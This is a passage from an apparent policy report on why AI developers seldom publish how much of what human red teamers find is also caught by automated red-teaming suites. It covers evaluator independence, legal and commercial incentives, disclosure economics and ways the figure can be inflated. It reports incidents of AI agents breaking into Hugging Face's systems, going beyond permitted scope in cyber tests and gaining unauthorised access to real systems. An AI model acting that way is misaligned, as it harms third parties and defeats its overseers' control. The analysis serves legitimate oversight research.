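| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted evidence, and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
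| Apollo Research at OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz | Confidential information, and staff conversations that OpenAI will not confirm | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

### How a report can soften without a veto

An evaluator can also hold back when no clause requires it. No company could veto the Frontier Risk Report, yet METR acknowledges that its need for strong working relationships with the companies affected the work. That need was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it led METR to set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

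It is good practice to leave out claims that are hard to defend. But an evaluator who hopes to return next year may demand stronger proof for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, and readers cannot check whether this has happened. A table ranking four companies by how many of the human testers' findings their automated suites missed would encourage the comparisons that METR tried to avoid. METR stands by its conclusions and says that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

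METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, faced similar pressures when they investigated a July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reports that the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

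OpenAI redacted non-public information from the investigators' report, and the investigators edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

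METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it discloses in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but evaluators still need access, and a group that a developer shuts out cannot study that developer's internal systems. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

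METR's confidentiality rules also limit what its staff can say informally. METR tells them to base any comments about AI developers on public information alone. Without these rules, companies would probably share much less confidential information with METR. But the rules also prevent a researcher who has seen a poor unpublished recall figure from hinting at it in conversation.

Developers also depend on evaluators, since a favourable report does little for them if nobody believes it. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. If a developer stopped working with METR after a critical report, it would probably draw more attention to the criticism. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold suggests that an established evaluator can use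 this leverage.

An individual expert in a red-teaming network has little bargaining power over publication. The developer decides whom to invite to the next project and can easily replace one person out of 20. An expert who wants more work may never ask for permission to publish, in which case the developer doesn't have to refuse.

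## Weighing the commercial and legal cost of a poor result

The experts' contracts don't stop the developer in the invented case from publishing that its suite found 26 of the 40 weaknesses people found, but its executives still have to decide whether to. A recall of 65% means that the suite missed 14 weaknesses that people found in a week, and a customer or a plaintiff's lawyer could use that against the company.

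### Customers and release dates

Developers use robustness as a selling point. When OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, it claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which GPT-Red had helped to train, failed a sixth as often on the company's hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark as its best production model of four months earlier. The same month, Schmidt and Xu (2026), two analysts at the advisory firm Gartner, told product leaders in *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone* that vendors with robust automated red teaming would earn trust. A low recall figure would weaken that sales pitch, because customers would see how much the automation misses.

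A poor result could lose a developer far more money than the comparison costs to run. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two business clients provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts that revenue at $35 billion for the year to September 2026, so the two clients could be worth around $7 billion a year. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing both for a year would mean an expected loss of about $7 million, roughly 50 times the $135,000 cost of the invented campaign.

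It is much less clear that customers would react. There seems to be no documented case of a large customer leaving a developer over a red-teaming result. When Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz attributed this mainly to how good its models were in practice compared with its rivals', and also mentioned data retention and the time of year.

A poor result could also make it harder to release models quickly. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the draft prospectus for Anthropic's share offering ties revenue to new models and calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. A developer on that schedule would like its automated suite to replace some weeks of human testing. High recall would support that change, but employees who wanted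 to delay a launch could cite low recall. No developer has said that this worries it. One that was worried would have a reason not to run the comparison at all, since leaving the figure out of the system card would do little to keep it from the company's own staff.

### Lawsuits, regulators and share offerings

The legal risk is easier to document. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that the states accuse the company of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, but still have to prove their case. OpenAI responded that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. Florida had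 already sued in June over similar claims.

Four nonprofits followed in November with a suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking the court to stop them from developing more advanced models. The suit draws on the companies' own admissions. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the suit's allegation that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", and reports that the plaintiffs cite past warnings from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The opening paragraph of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also mentions that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken out in July. Lawyers who cite a late discovery would presumably also cite a system card admitting that the company's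 tests had missed 14 of 40 known weaknesses.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. About two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites Axios as saying the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and will later subpoena other organisations. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said, when it confirmed the inquiry, whether it had found any violation.

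Legal risk is well documented, but the reporting on these cases does not mention any comparison of human and automated red teaming. The idea that legal risk discourages developers from publishing such comparisons is therefore an inference.

A developer also can't avoid this risk just by not publishing. A regulator with a subpoena, or a plaintiff who gets far enough to demand documents, may still obtain the figure. The table sets out hypothetical arguments each side might make if someone were harmed through a weakness like those the suite missed. None of them comes from the lawsuits.

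| What the developer did | What a plaintiff or regulator could argue | What the developer could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Never compared the two lists | It relied on the suite without checking what the suite missed | No rule or common practice required the check |
| Measured 65% and kept it private | It knew about the gap while it advertised thorough testing | It fixed the 14 weaknesses and never claimed a higher figure |
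| Measured 65% and published it | It knew about the gap and launched anyway | It fixed the 14 weaknesses and told everyone about the gap |

In a deception case, a developer that measured recall and withheld the result is probably in the worst position. The states' suits accuse OpenAI of overstating its safety, and a published recall figure of 65% would be some defence against that kind of claim. Publication would help less in a negligence case, because it would also prove what the company knew. A cautious lawyer might reasonably prefer that nobody calculate recall. Legal fear therefore better explains why a developer would never run a comparison than why it would finish one and hide the result.

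A developer could also ask its lawyers to direct the comparison and then claim that the result is legally privileged. Anthropic can redact privileged information even under its most open arrangement with METR.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to warn investors about its risks. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in the registration statement Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, used 38 pages for its risk factors.

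Wang and Soni quote the draft filing as saying that models' awareness of being evaluated creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It adds that Anthropic may not discover some of a model's capabilities until after release. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the filing also warns that people may get around safeguards such as automated classifiers, and that Anthropic cannot guarantee it will correctly judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

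In its filing, the company warns that its tests might miss something, so it is not simply afraid to admit this. But a broad warning is much safer for a company than a number, because it protects the company if something goes wrong, applies to every rival too, and cannot be used to show the next year that results got worse. An investor who lost money could point to a recall figure of 65% and ask why the company had written only that its tests might miss something. Mowshowitz considers much of the filing boilerplate and thinks it plays down the danger.

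OpenAI is preparing its own share offering, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Both companies therefore had unusually strong reasons in late 2026 to have lawyers check every number before publication, but the share offerings can't explain why neither company published recall figures in 2024.

### Why silence should look like bad news

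Economists' theory of voluntary disclosure starts from the surprising result that even companies with poor results will publish them if publishing is free, nobody can lie, and everyone knows the companies have the results. Suppose five developers have measured recalls of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. If all five keep quiet, readers can only assume that each has the average, 50%. The developers with 90% and 70% therefore gain by publishing. Readers then know that the other three average 30%, so the developer with 50% publishes too. That leaves an average of 20%, so the developer with 30% publishes. Only the developer with 10% stays silent, and readers can infer its recall.

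Grossman and Milgrom each showed this in 1981, and economists call it unravelling. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the conditions it needs: disclosure is free, readers know that the company has the information, and they are sceptical when it keeps quiet.

Verrecchia (1983) showed that when publishing has a cost, only results above some cut-off are published. Suppose that recall is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, every developer has measured it, and publishing costs each one as much as a drop of *c* in the recall that readers credit it with. If the cut-off is *t*, developers that don't publish average *t*/2, and readers credit them with that. A developer exactly at the cut-off is indifferent, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. A cost worth 10 points of recall therefore stops every developer below 20% from publishing,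 and a cost worth 50 points stops all of them.

The cost could include anything from lost customers to legal fees. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which combines these models, counts the expense of collecting and verifying the data and the risk of being sued for disclosing or not disclosing it. It treats a company that never obtained the information as having an infinite disclosure cost.

### When readers don't know whether a figure exists

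Dye (1985) studied that last case, which is the closest to red teaming. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) says that in his setting, a company with evidence can pretend to have none, because nobody can prove a lack of evidence. Readers of a system card that omits recall likewise can't tell whether the developer has no figure or is withholding one.

Suppose again that recall is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that a developer has measured it with probability *p*. Publishing is free, and the developer wants readers to think its recall is as high as possible. If it has measured its recall, it will publish when the figure is higher than readers would otherwise assume. Readers assume that a silent developer has the average recall of all silent developers, so the cut-off for publishing, *t*, must equal that average.

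There are two kinds of silent developer. A share 1 − *p* of all developers never measured, and their recall averages ½. A share *pt* measured and got a result below *t*, and theirs averages *t*/2. The average over both groups is

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives

*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0

and the positive solution is

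*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

The cut-off is 0.41 when *p* = 0.5 and 0.24 when *p* = 0.9. When readers think a developer is more likely to have measured recall, they take silence as a worse sign, so the developer is willing to disclose a lower recall.

| Chance that a developer has measured | Publishes recall above | Of 100 developers: publish | Measured but keep quiet | Never measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
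| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90 | 9 | 1 |

With *p* = 0.5, 71 of 100 developers publish no figure, but only 21 of them are hiding one. They can do this because the other 50 have no figure to publish.

This model doesn't fit very well with what developers do. It predicts that some developers will always stay silent, but also that those with good results will publish. The cut-off never rises above 0.5, so the developer with 65% would publish whatever the value of *p*. The share of developers that stay silent is √(1 − *p*), so if 95 out of 100 publish nothing, the model implies that only about 10 have measured recall.

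Almost no real developers publish recall. In this model, the obvious explanation is that hardly any of them have measured it. The cost of publishing could also explain this, but only if it were large. With *p* = 0.5, a developer with 65% recall would withhold the result only if publishing it cost the equivalent of at least about 22 points of recall. A company about to sell shares might fear lawsuits that much, though outsiders can't measure this.

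Readers may also expect more than the model assumes. A customer who thinks the suite catches nearly everything will be disappointed by 65%, and a developer that knows this will not publish the figure. The model also assumes that every published figure is honest, although generous matching can inflate recall. A developer gains less from a good result that nobody can check, so it has less reason to publish one.

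### Asking only whether a developer has measured

Suppose a rule required each developer to state truthfully whether it had measured recall, but not what the result was. If a developer answered no, readers would still assume a recall of 50%. A developer that answered yes but gave no figure would be in the same position as the five developers with known results, where each disclosure lowers what readers assume about those still silent and pushes the next developer to publish. Unless publishing was costly, the rule would lead developers to publish most of the figures without requiring them to.

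But the rule would also make measuring less attractive. With *p* = 0.5 and no rule, readers credit a developer that measures with about 59% on average, because it publishes good results and hides bad ones, and credit one that doesn't measure with 41%. Under the rule both averages are 50%, so a developer that cared only about its reputation would skip measuring and save the $135,000. A developer that also hoped to improve the suite would still want to measure.

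False answers would be a problem too, though a developer takes a bigger legal risk by denying that a figure exists than by not mentioning it.

### Gray Swan's interest in both kinds of testing

Gray Swan, which ran the competition that OpenAI later used to test GPT-Red, also has something to lose from a poor result, like the developer. It sells human and automated testing to many of the largest developers. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a translated profile of the company, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among its clients and reports that 11 system cards for leading models mention it. Investors valued Gray Swan at $200 million when it raised $40 million.

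Gray Swan runs Arena, a competition platform where about 15,000 people attack models. Arena isn't its main product, and the company uses the attacks to train Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. Forbes describes this human data as the company's advantage.

The attacks are therefore a commercial asset, and Gray Swan has a good reason not to release them all, even where they pose no danger, because a competitor could train its own attacker on them. Publishing how many of the human findings Shade also made would not reveal the attacks, although a detailed breakdown might show competitors where Shade is weak.

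It isn't obvious which result Gray Swan would prefer. High recall would help it sell Shade but might make customers question paying for human testers too. Low recall would reflect badly on Shade but give customers a good reason to buy both. A company that sells only automated tests would have a clearer reason to want high recall.

Leading developers provide most of Gray Swan's revenue, so it has reason to avoid publishing anything that embarrasses them. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and chairs the safety committee that oversees major launches and will hear Transluce's disputes with OpenAI. There is no sign that Kolter has influenced what Gray Swan or OpenAI publishes about recall, but he would be poorly placed to judge a dispute about Gray Swan's tests.

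Gray Swan's commercial interests evidently don't prevent it from publishing totals that make its clients look vulnerable. The paper on its late-2025 competition, for instance, reported that people broke all 13 models.

### Evidence that developers publish selectively

Published comparisons of people and automation look selective. Of the four described earlier, three found that automation did better or helped, and all three came from companies that build automated red-teaming tools. The fourth, in which people did better, came from researchers with no product to promote. OpenAI's GPT-Red result is the clearest case, because the comparison appeared alongside a new model that GPT-Red had helped to protect.

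However, four comparisons are very few, and there is a more ordinary explanation. Companies announce tools that work. A team whose automated attacker did worse than people would probably improve it before writing a paper, without consulting a lawyer.

OpenAI also published some results that show weaknesses in its models, including its current one. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. GPT-5.6 did better, but it resisted only a little over half of the attacks on some of the hardest tests that OpenAI had kept out of its training, and up to 89% on others.

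The incident reports are stronger evidence against a simple version of the theory, that developers hide whatever makes them look bad. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a far more damaging disclosure than a low recall figure would be. In September it disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*.

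Dye's model is consistent with some of this, because silence protects a company only while outsiders doubt that it has anything to disclose. Hugging Face had made the break-in public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could not have kept all of it secret. Outsiders also knew first about some failures in cyber tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, which, by OpenAI's account, told the company on 3 August that models had gone beyond the permitted scope. Two of the 19 events involved an OpenAI model and the other 17 involved another lab's models, so the disclosure was not entirely unflattering to OpenAI.

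The visits to government websites are harder to explain this way. If OpenAI found them in its own records before any agency noticed, it disclosed bad news that it might have kept secret. It might have expected the story to leak, thought that regulators would be harsher if they discovered the visits themselves, or believed that people ought to know. The same motives could apply to recall, but a break-in has victims and leaves traces on other people's computers, while a company can keep a low recall figure private for years without outsiders having reason to ask about it.

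### Perhaps nobody has asked

Developers may not publish recall because nobody asks them for it. Anthropic's transparency report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, contains its answers to an official questionnaire. One question reads, in part, "Describe how your organization conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)". Anthropic referred readers to its website, where its *Voluntary Commitments* lists internal and external red teaming among the techniques it may use. The question is about method, so a developer could answer it fully without comparing automated and human red teaming.

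Business customers may not need the developer's recall figure either. Snowflake, a data company that sells AI agents, uses Gray Swan's software to attack its own products, according to Forbes. A buyer learns more about its own risk by testing the system as it will use it than from the developer's recall on a general campaign. Smaller customers can't easily run such tests, but most are probably unfamiliar with recall in this sense.

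This explanation fits the near-total absence of published recall figures better than selective publication does. If developers were measuring recall and hiding only bad results, one with 90% recall would probably have published it by now. OpenAI had a good opportunity to report recall when it announced GPT-Red, but it reported success rates instead. GPT-Red's recall might have been low, OpenAI might not have calculated it, or the authors might have thought readers wouldn't care.

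Readers' indifference also removes a pressure to publish, because a customer who has never thought about recall doesn't assume the worst when a system card leaves it out. A developer with 20% recall therefore loses nothing by withholding the figure, and even one with 90% gains little by publishing it. This explanation is more convincing for the years before 2026 than for the end of that year, when eight states were in court over whether OpenAI had misled people about the adequacy of its safety testing.

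## Publishing aggregate recall figures

An aggregate recall figure is recall published as a total or by broad category, without the attacks themselves. A developer that wanted to answer questions about its suite would also have to publish a short account of how it produced the figure.

### What a usable statement contains

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. They ask developers to report the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the make-up of any human comparison group, how often graders agreed, and how uncertain the result is. They treat red teaming as a different kind of test that raises many of the same issues. A statement about recall could use most of their items, but it would also need a matching rule and the suite's budget. Here is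 such a statement for the invented campaign, with some details added.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Chatbot version 4.2, frozen on 26 February with its filters, tools and hidden instructions |
| Dates | People and suite both tested it from 1 to 5 March; reviewers finished matching on 26 March |
| Scope | Eight types of harm, in English and Spanish; an attack counts if it works at least once in five tries |
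| Human testers | 20 outside experts in security, medicine and law, paid $150 an hour for 800 hours in total |
| Automated budget | One run of 100,000 queries |
| Findings | 40 from people and 60 from the suite, all reproduced by hand; 26 on both lists, 14 from people only, 34 from the suite only |
| Matching rule | Same harmful behaviour, same route into the system, same general technique; strict reviewers would accept 22 matches and generous ones 30 |
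| Overall recall | 26 of 40, or 65% (95% interval 50% to 78%); 16 of 30, or 53%, without weaknesses that the suite caught using earlier testers' prompts |
| Severe recall | 3 of 8, or 37.5% (14% to 69%) |
| Fixes | Staff fixed and retested all 74 weaknesses by 30 April |

The statement fits on one page and does not describe any attacks. Of the two overall figures, 53% is the better guide to how much the suite would find without human help.

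The number of findings needs the most explanation, because testers use "finding" to mean different things. Software on the Dreadnode platform, which Dheekonda and colleagues describe, turns every attack into findings, each of which records a prompt, the target's response and a severity grade. A developer that counted these records could report hundreds of findings about the same weakness.

### How a developer could inflate the figure

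Nobody has to lie to turn 65% into something better. The table applies five methods to the invented campaign.

| What the developer does | Recall it can report | What would expose or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Hires testers who never try long conversations | 22 of 26, or 85% | Publishing the testers' hours and expertise, and how many of the suite's findings they missed |
| Matches loosely | 30 of 40, or 75% | An outsider who checks the matches |
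| Splits five of the easy findings that the suite caught into five each | 46 of 60, or 77% | A written rule, applied before anyone knows what the suite caught |
| Copies the 14 missed findings into the suite and reruns it | 40 of 40, or 100% | A dated copy of the suite, lodged with an outsider before the campaign |
| Runs the suite five times and publishes the best run | About 74% on average | A plan that fixes the number of runs, and publication of every run |

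The 85% figure excludes the 14 findings that came from long conversations. The suite caught only four of those findings. The 74% figure is based on an assumed 65% chance that each run catches each human finding.

Hiring weak testers is the hardest of these to detect, because it looks like saving money. It can also happen by accident. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, most company red teamers have limited proficiency in linguistic, cultural, legal or ethical matters, so a team of good engineers may never try whole classes of attack.

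Reporting what each method found that the other missed helps readers recognize a very weak human team. If three interns found five weaknesses and the suite caught all five, recall would be 100%, but readers would see that the interns had missed 55 of the suite's 60. This reporting does little to reveal a single blind spot in a competent team. The invented experts found 26 of the suite's 60 weaknesses, or 43%, and would have found 22, or 37%, if they hadn't tried long conversations. Readers wouldn't notice that difference, so the statement also has to include what the testers tried.

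Publishing only the good rounds is mostly a problem in automated red teaming, where another run costs little. Vaccaro (2026) argues that cheap repetition and a lack of reporting norms make selective choices in experiments with AI agents easy to exploit and hard to detect. She proposes preregistration, which means filing a dated plan before seeing any results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls this practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and its experiments show that the choice of scoring method can create or reverse an apparent result. Carro, Burnell and colleagues have since drafted a general protocol, *PREP-Eval*, for registering and reporting AI evaluations.

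Registering a red-teaming plan would be a small change for security staff. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) explains that red teams in conventional cybersecurity agree the scope, rules and threat model with the host organisation before they start. A developer could add the matching rule and the number of runs to that agreement, and keep it sealed until the results come out so that it gives attackers no hints.

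A developer could freeze its suite, register the plan, and then measure recall against the next human campaign, so that staff couldn't copy the campaign's findings into the suite beforehand. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) took a similar approach to a different problem. It tried out its method on 14 existing models, registered the final version on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released afterwards. The first of the six was the formal test, and the other five showed whether the result held up.

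Registration has a loophole, since a developer can run a private trial first and register only when it expects a good result. A trial with 20 outside experts would be expensive and hard to keep quiet, but a trial with employees would not.

Hiring an outsider to verify the 26 claimed matches would cost only $1,950, at half an hour per match and $150 an hour. Checking only the claimed matches is enough to catch loose matching, because a developer has no motive to hide a match it could have counted.

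### Delays, small categories and subtraction

A developer can publish a total such as 26 of 40 as soon as reviewers have checked it. If it holds back the figure for severe cases while it improves the suite, it should do so whether the figure is good or bad, so that readers can't infer the result from the delay. Before the campaign starts, the developer should also set a deadline for publishing that figure, perhaps six months after the campaign ends. Without a deadline, readers can't tell whether the developer is delaying the figure or has decided to withhold it.

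Breakdowns by category need a minimum number of human findings in each category. If the minimum were five, the developer could publish the result for severe findings (3 of 8) but not the result for medicines (0 of 3). It would merge medicines into long conversations, where the suite caught 4 of 14. Staff have to merge categories by size alone, because merging categories when their results were bad would be another way to make the suite look better than it is.

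Merging categories does not hide a small figure if readers can calculate it from other published figures. Suppose the developer publishes 4 of 14 for all long conversations and 4 of 11 for long conversations on subjects other than medicines. Readers can subtract to get 0 of 3 for long conversations about medicines. Statistical offices have the same problem with census tables, so when they hide one small number, they usually hide a second to stop anyone from calculating the first.

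Readers can also subtract one report's figures from the next. If the developer corrects its statement in June to include one late discovery, and the figure for long conversations changes from 4 of 14 to 4 of 15, attackers learn that someone recently found a weakness there that the suite missed and that may still be open. The developer should save late discoveries for the next campaign's statement. The difference between any two published tables should also meet the minimum of five. Staff can check this by subtracting the tables before they publish.

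None of these rules prevents every disclosure. A category where the suite caught 0 of 6 findings passes the size test but still reveals that the suite missed all six. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues suggest a procedure they designed for hazardous biological details. The developer leaves the detail out of its public report, shows it to an independent body, and includes that body's statement in the report.

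### What happened when the US required clinical-trial results

All of this assumes that the developer is willing to publish. Medicine has tried requiring publication, because companies were publishing good trial results and withholding bad ones. A requirement might appeal here for much the same reason.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products and medical devices, but not the earliest safety trials. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains that sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and submit summary results within 12 months of the last measurement of the main outcome. The results appear as standard tables in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. A sponsor that fails to report can be fined more than $10,000 a day.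 The government took until 2016 to write detailed rules on which trials the law covered.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (*The Lancet*, 2020) was the first audit under those rules. Of 4,209 trials due to report by September 2019, sponsors had reported results for 1,722 (40.9%) on time and for 2,686 (63.8%) at any time. On-time reporting had stopped improving by mid-2018. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines. They found no record that it had collected any.

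Compliance varied by type of sponsor, which helps in guessing how AI companies would behave. Commercial sponsors' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government, non-commercial sponsors. Organisations with many registered trials complied far more often than those with few, and trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest compliance. But once a trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored it.

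Newer figures are somewhat better. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry, and that it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* contrasts this with 21.5% from an independent tracker. The campaign group blames the gap on a badly written law, which forces officials to check each trial's files to decide whether the law applies. By then the FDA had sent eight formal warning letters and had not fined anyone. It sent two more letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

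Drug study results are also still published late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that their results took more than a year on average to be made public.

The law seems to have worked best where companies wanted the regulator's approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) looked at trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of 101 trials from before the law, and for all 41 trials that it covered. Before the law, researchers had left 10 of 29 unsuccessful trials unpublished and described another 7 misleadingly. Afterwards they published all 6 unsuccessful trials, one of them misleadingly. The numbers are small, and medical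 journals had also begun to insist on registration, so the law may not explain all of the improvement.

A posted result can still be wrong or empty. Talebi, Redberg and Ross compared registry entries for large trials with the corresponding articles in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials (*Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, 2020). In Europe, where sponsors have a similar duty, some have uploaded summaries with no participant numbers, no main results or the data blacked out, according to a preprint covered in Citeline's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026). A law on recall could easily lead developers to publish statements like "the suite caught most findings" without giving the matching rule.

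### Where the comparison with medicine fails

The biggest difference is that drug companies have to run trials anyway. The 2007 law sets no requirements on how a trial is designed or conducted, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026). It doesn't need to, because a company can't normally get a drug approved without good trials. No regulator requires a paired campaign before a chatbot goes on sale, so a developer could obey a law on reporting recall by never measuring it.

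A 12-month deadline, as used for drug trials, would also be too slow for AI. A drug is chemically the same a year after its trial, but OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 in about six months, so most recall figures would appear after the system they describe had been replaced. Publishing a drug's side effects doesn't help anyone make the drug more harmful, whereas publishing recall by category could help an attacker a little. US trial law offers a precedent for dealing with that risk, because it allows time-limited certificates of delay, mostly for products that the FDA has not yet approved. Of the trials that DeVito and colleagues examined, 666 had one.

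A regulator would have a shorter list to check in AI than the FDA has in clinical trials. The FDA has to pursue thousands of sponsors over trials that few people have heard of, while only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they announce each release themselves.

### Whether a single figure would mislead

Developers could object that buyers would use recall to rank products, which it can't do. Recall measures the suite rather than the product, and it depends on the human testers, who differ between companies. A developer that hired expert attackers might report 50% recall and lose a contract to a rival that hired beginners and reported 90%.

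Even with identical testers, the samples are too small to distinguish developers with similar recall. If two developers each have 40 human findings and report recall of 60% and 70%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends from about 11 points in favour of the first to 31 in favour of the second. Running the suites more often would remove only part of this uncertainty and would require many runs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) calculates that 30 runs per attacker give about an 80% chance of detecting a very large difference, roughly 50% versus 86%.

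A more basic version of this complaint is that red teaming isn't a measuring instrument at all. Chouldechova and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of it as a "qualitative approach" that can precede quantitative tests, which is fair for open-ended probing. But developers already publish attack success rates from red teaming, including GPT-Red's 84%, and buyers can misread those at least as badly as recall figures. It is hard to see why recall should have to meet a higher standard.

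Tuning is a more serious worry. Once executives care about recall, engineers will train the suite to imitate human testers. Suppose human testers find 40 weaknesses. One suite catches 36 of them and two others, while a second catches 26 of them and 34 others. Recall is 90% for the first suite and 65% for the second, but with the human findings included, the first developer knows about 42 weaknesses and the second knows about 74. Measuring against a new human campaign each time prevents simple copying, but recall still doesn't count weaknesses that only the suite finds. The developer has to publish the number of those weaknesses alongside recall, though headline writers will probably still use the recall figure.

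These objections are strong against a bare percentage but much weaker against the full statement, which includes the interval, the testers and the extra findings. If a developer repeats the same protocol each year, both it and outsiders can use the figure to see whether its suite is improving. Comparing two companies would require common testers and a common matching rule, and neither exists.

### A duty to state only whether a comparison exists

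A much smaller obligation would avoid most of these problems. Each system card would include a sentence on whether anyone at the company had matched human findings against the suite's output, for that system or an earlier version. The developer would add the date and the number of human findings if someone had done this, or a reason if no one had.

McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers for similar statements about benchmarks. They recommend that a developer that uses a model to grade answers report whether it compared the automatic grader with human graders, and that a developer that used no human baseline explain why one would not have been appropriate or feasible.

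A yes-or-no answer contains nothing an attacker could use, and the developer can't improve it by loose matching. Outsiders would also learn whether a missing figure was withheld or never calculated. Enforcement would be far easier than with clinical trials, because anyone can read a system card and see that the answer is missing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports against the *STREAM* list in this way.

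The smaller duty would not show how good the suite is. Under the disclosure model described earlier, it would encourage developers that have a figure to publish it, but would also encourage others not to measure one. Requiring developers to explain why they have no figure would make not measuring slightly less attractive. OpenAI, for example, would have to explain why it had not matched two sets of attacks on GPT-5.1 that it already appears to have.

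The wording would need to define what counts as a comparison. An engineer's informal tally probably shouldn't count, but a written one that reached a manager should, even if lawyers commissioned it. The wording should also include the number of findings, because a developer could match five old ones in an afternoon and truthfully answer that yes, it had made a comparison.

For now, the smaller duty looks like the better legal requirement. Researchers have not agreed on how to match findings, and a law requiring recall figures would fix a definition before anyone had tested one. It makes more sense for a few developers to try the full statement voluntarily, ideally with the same matching rule, so that others can find out where the rule fails.

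## Giving the results to safety institutes, regulators and auditors

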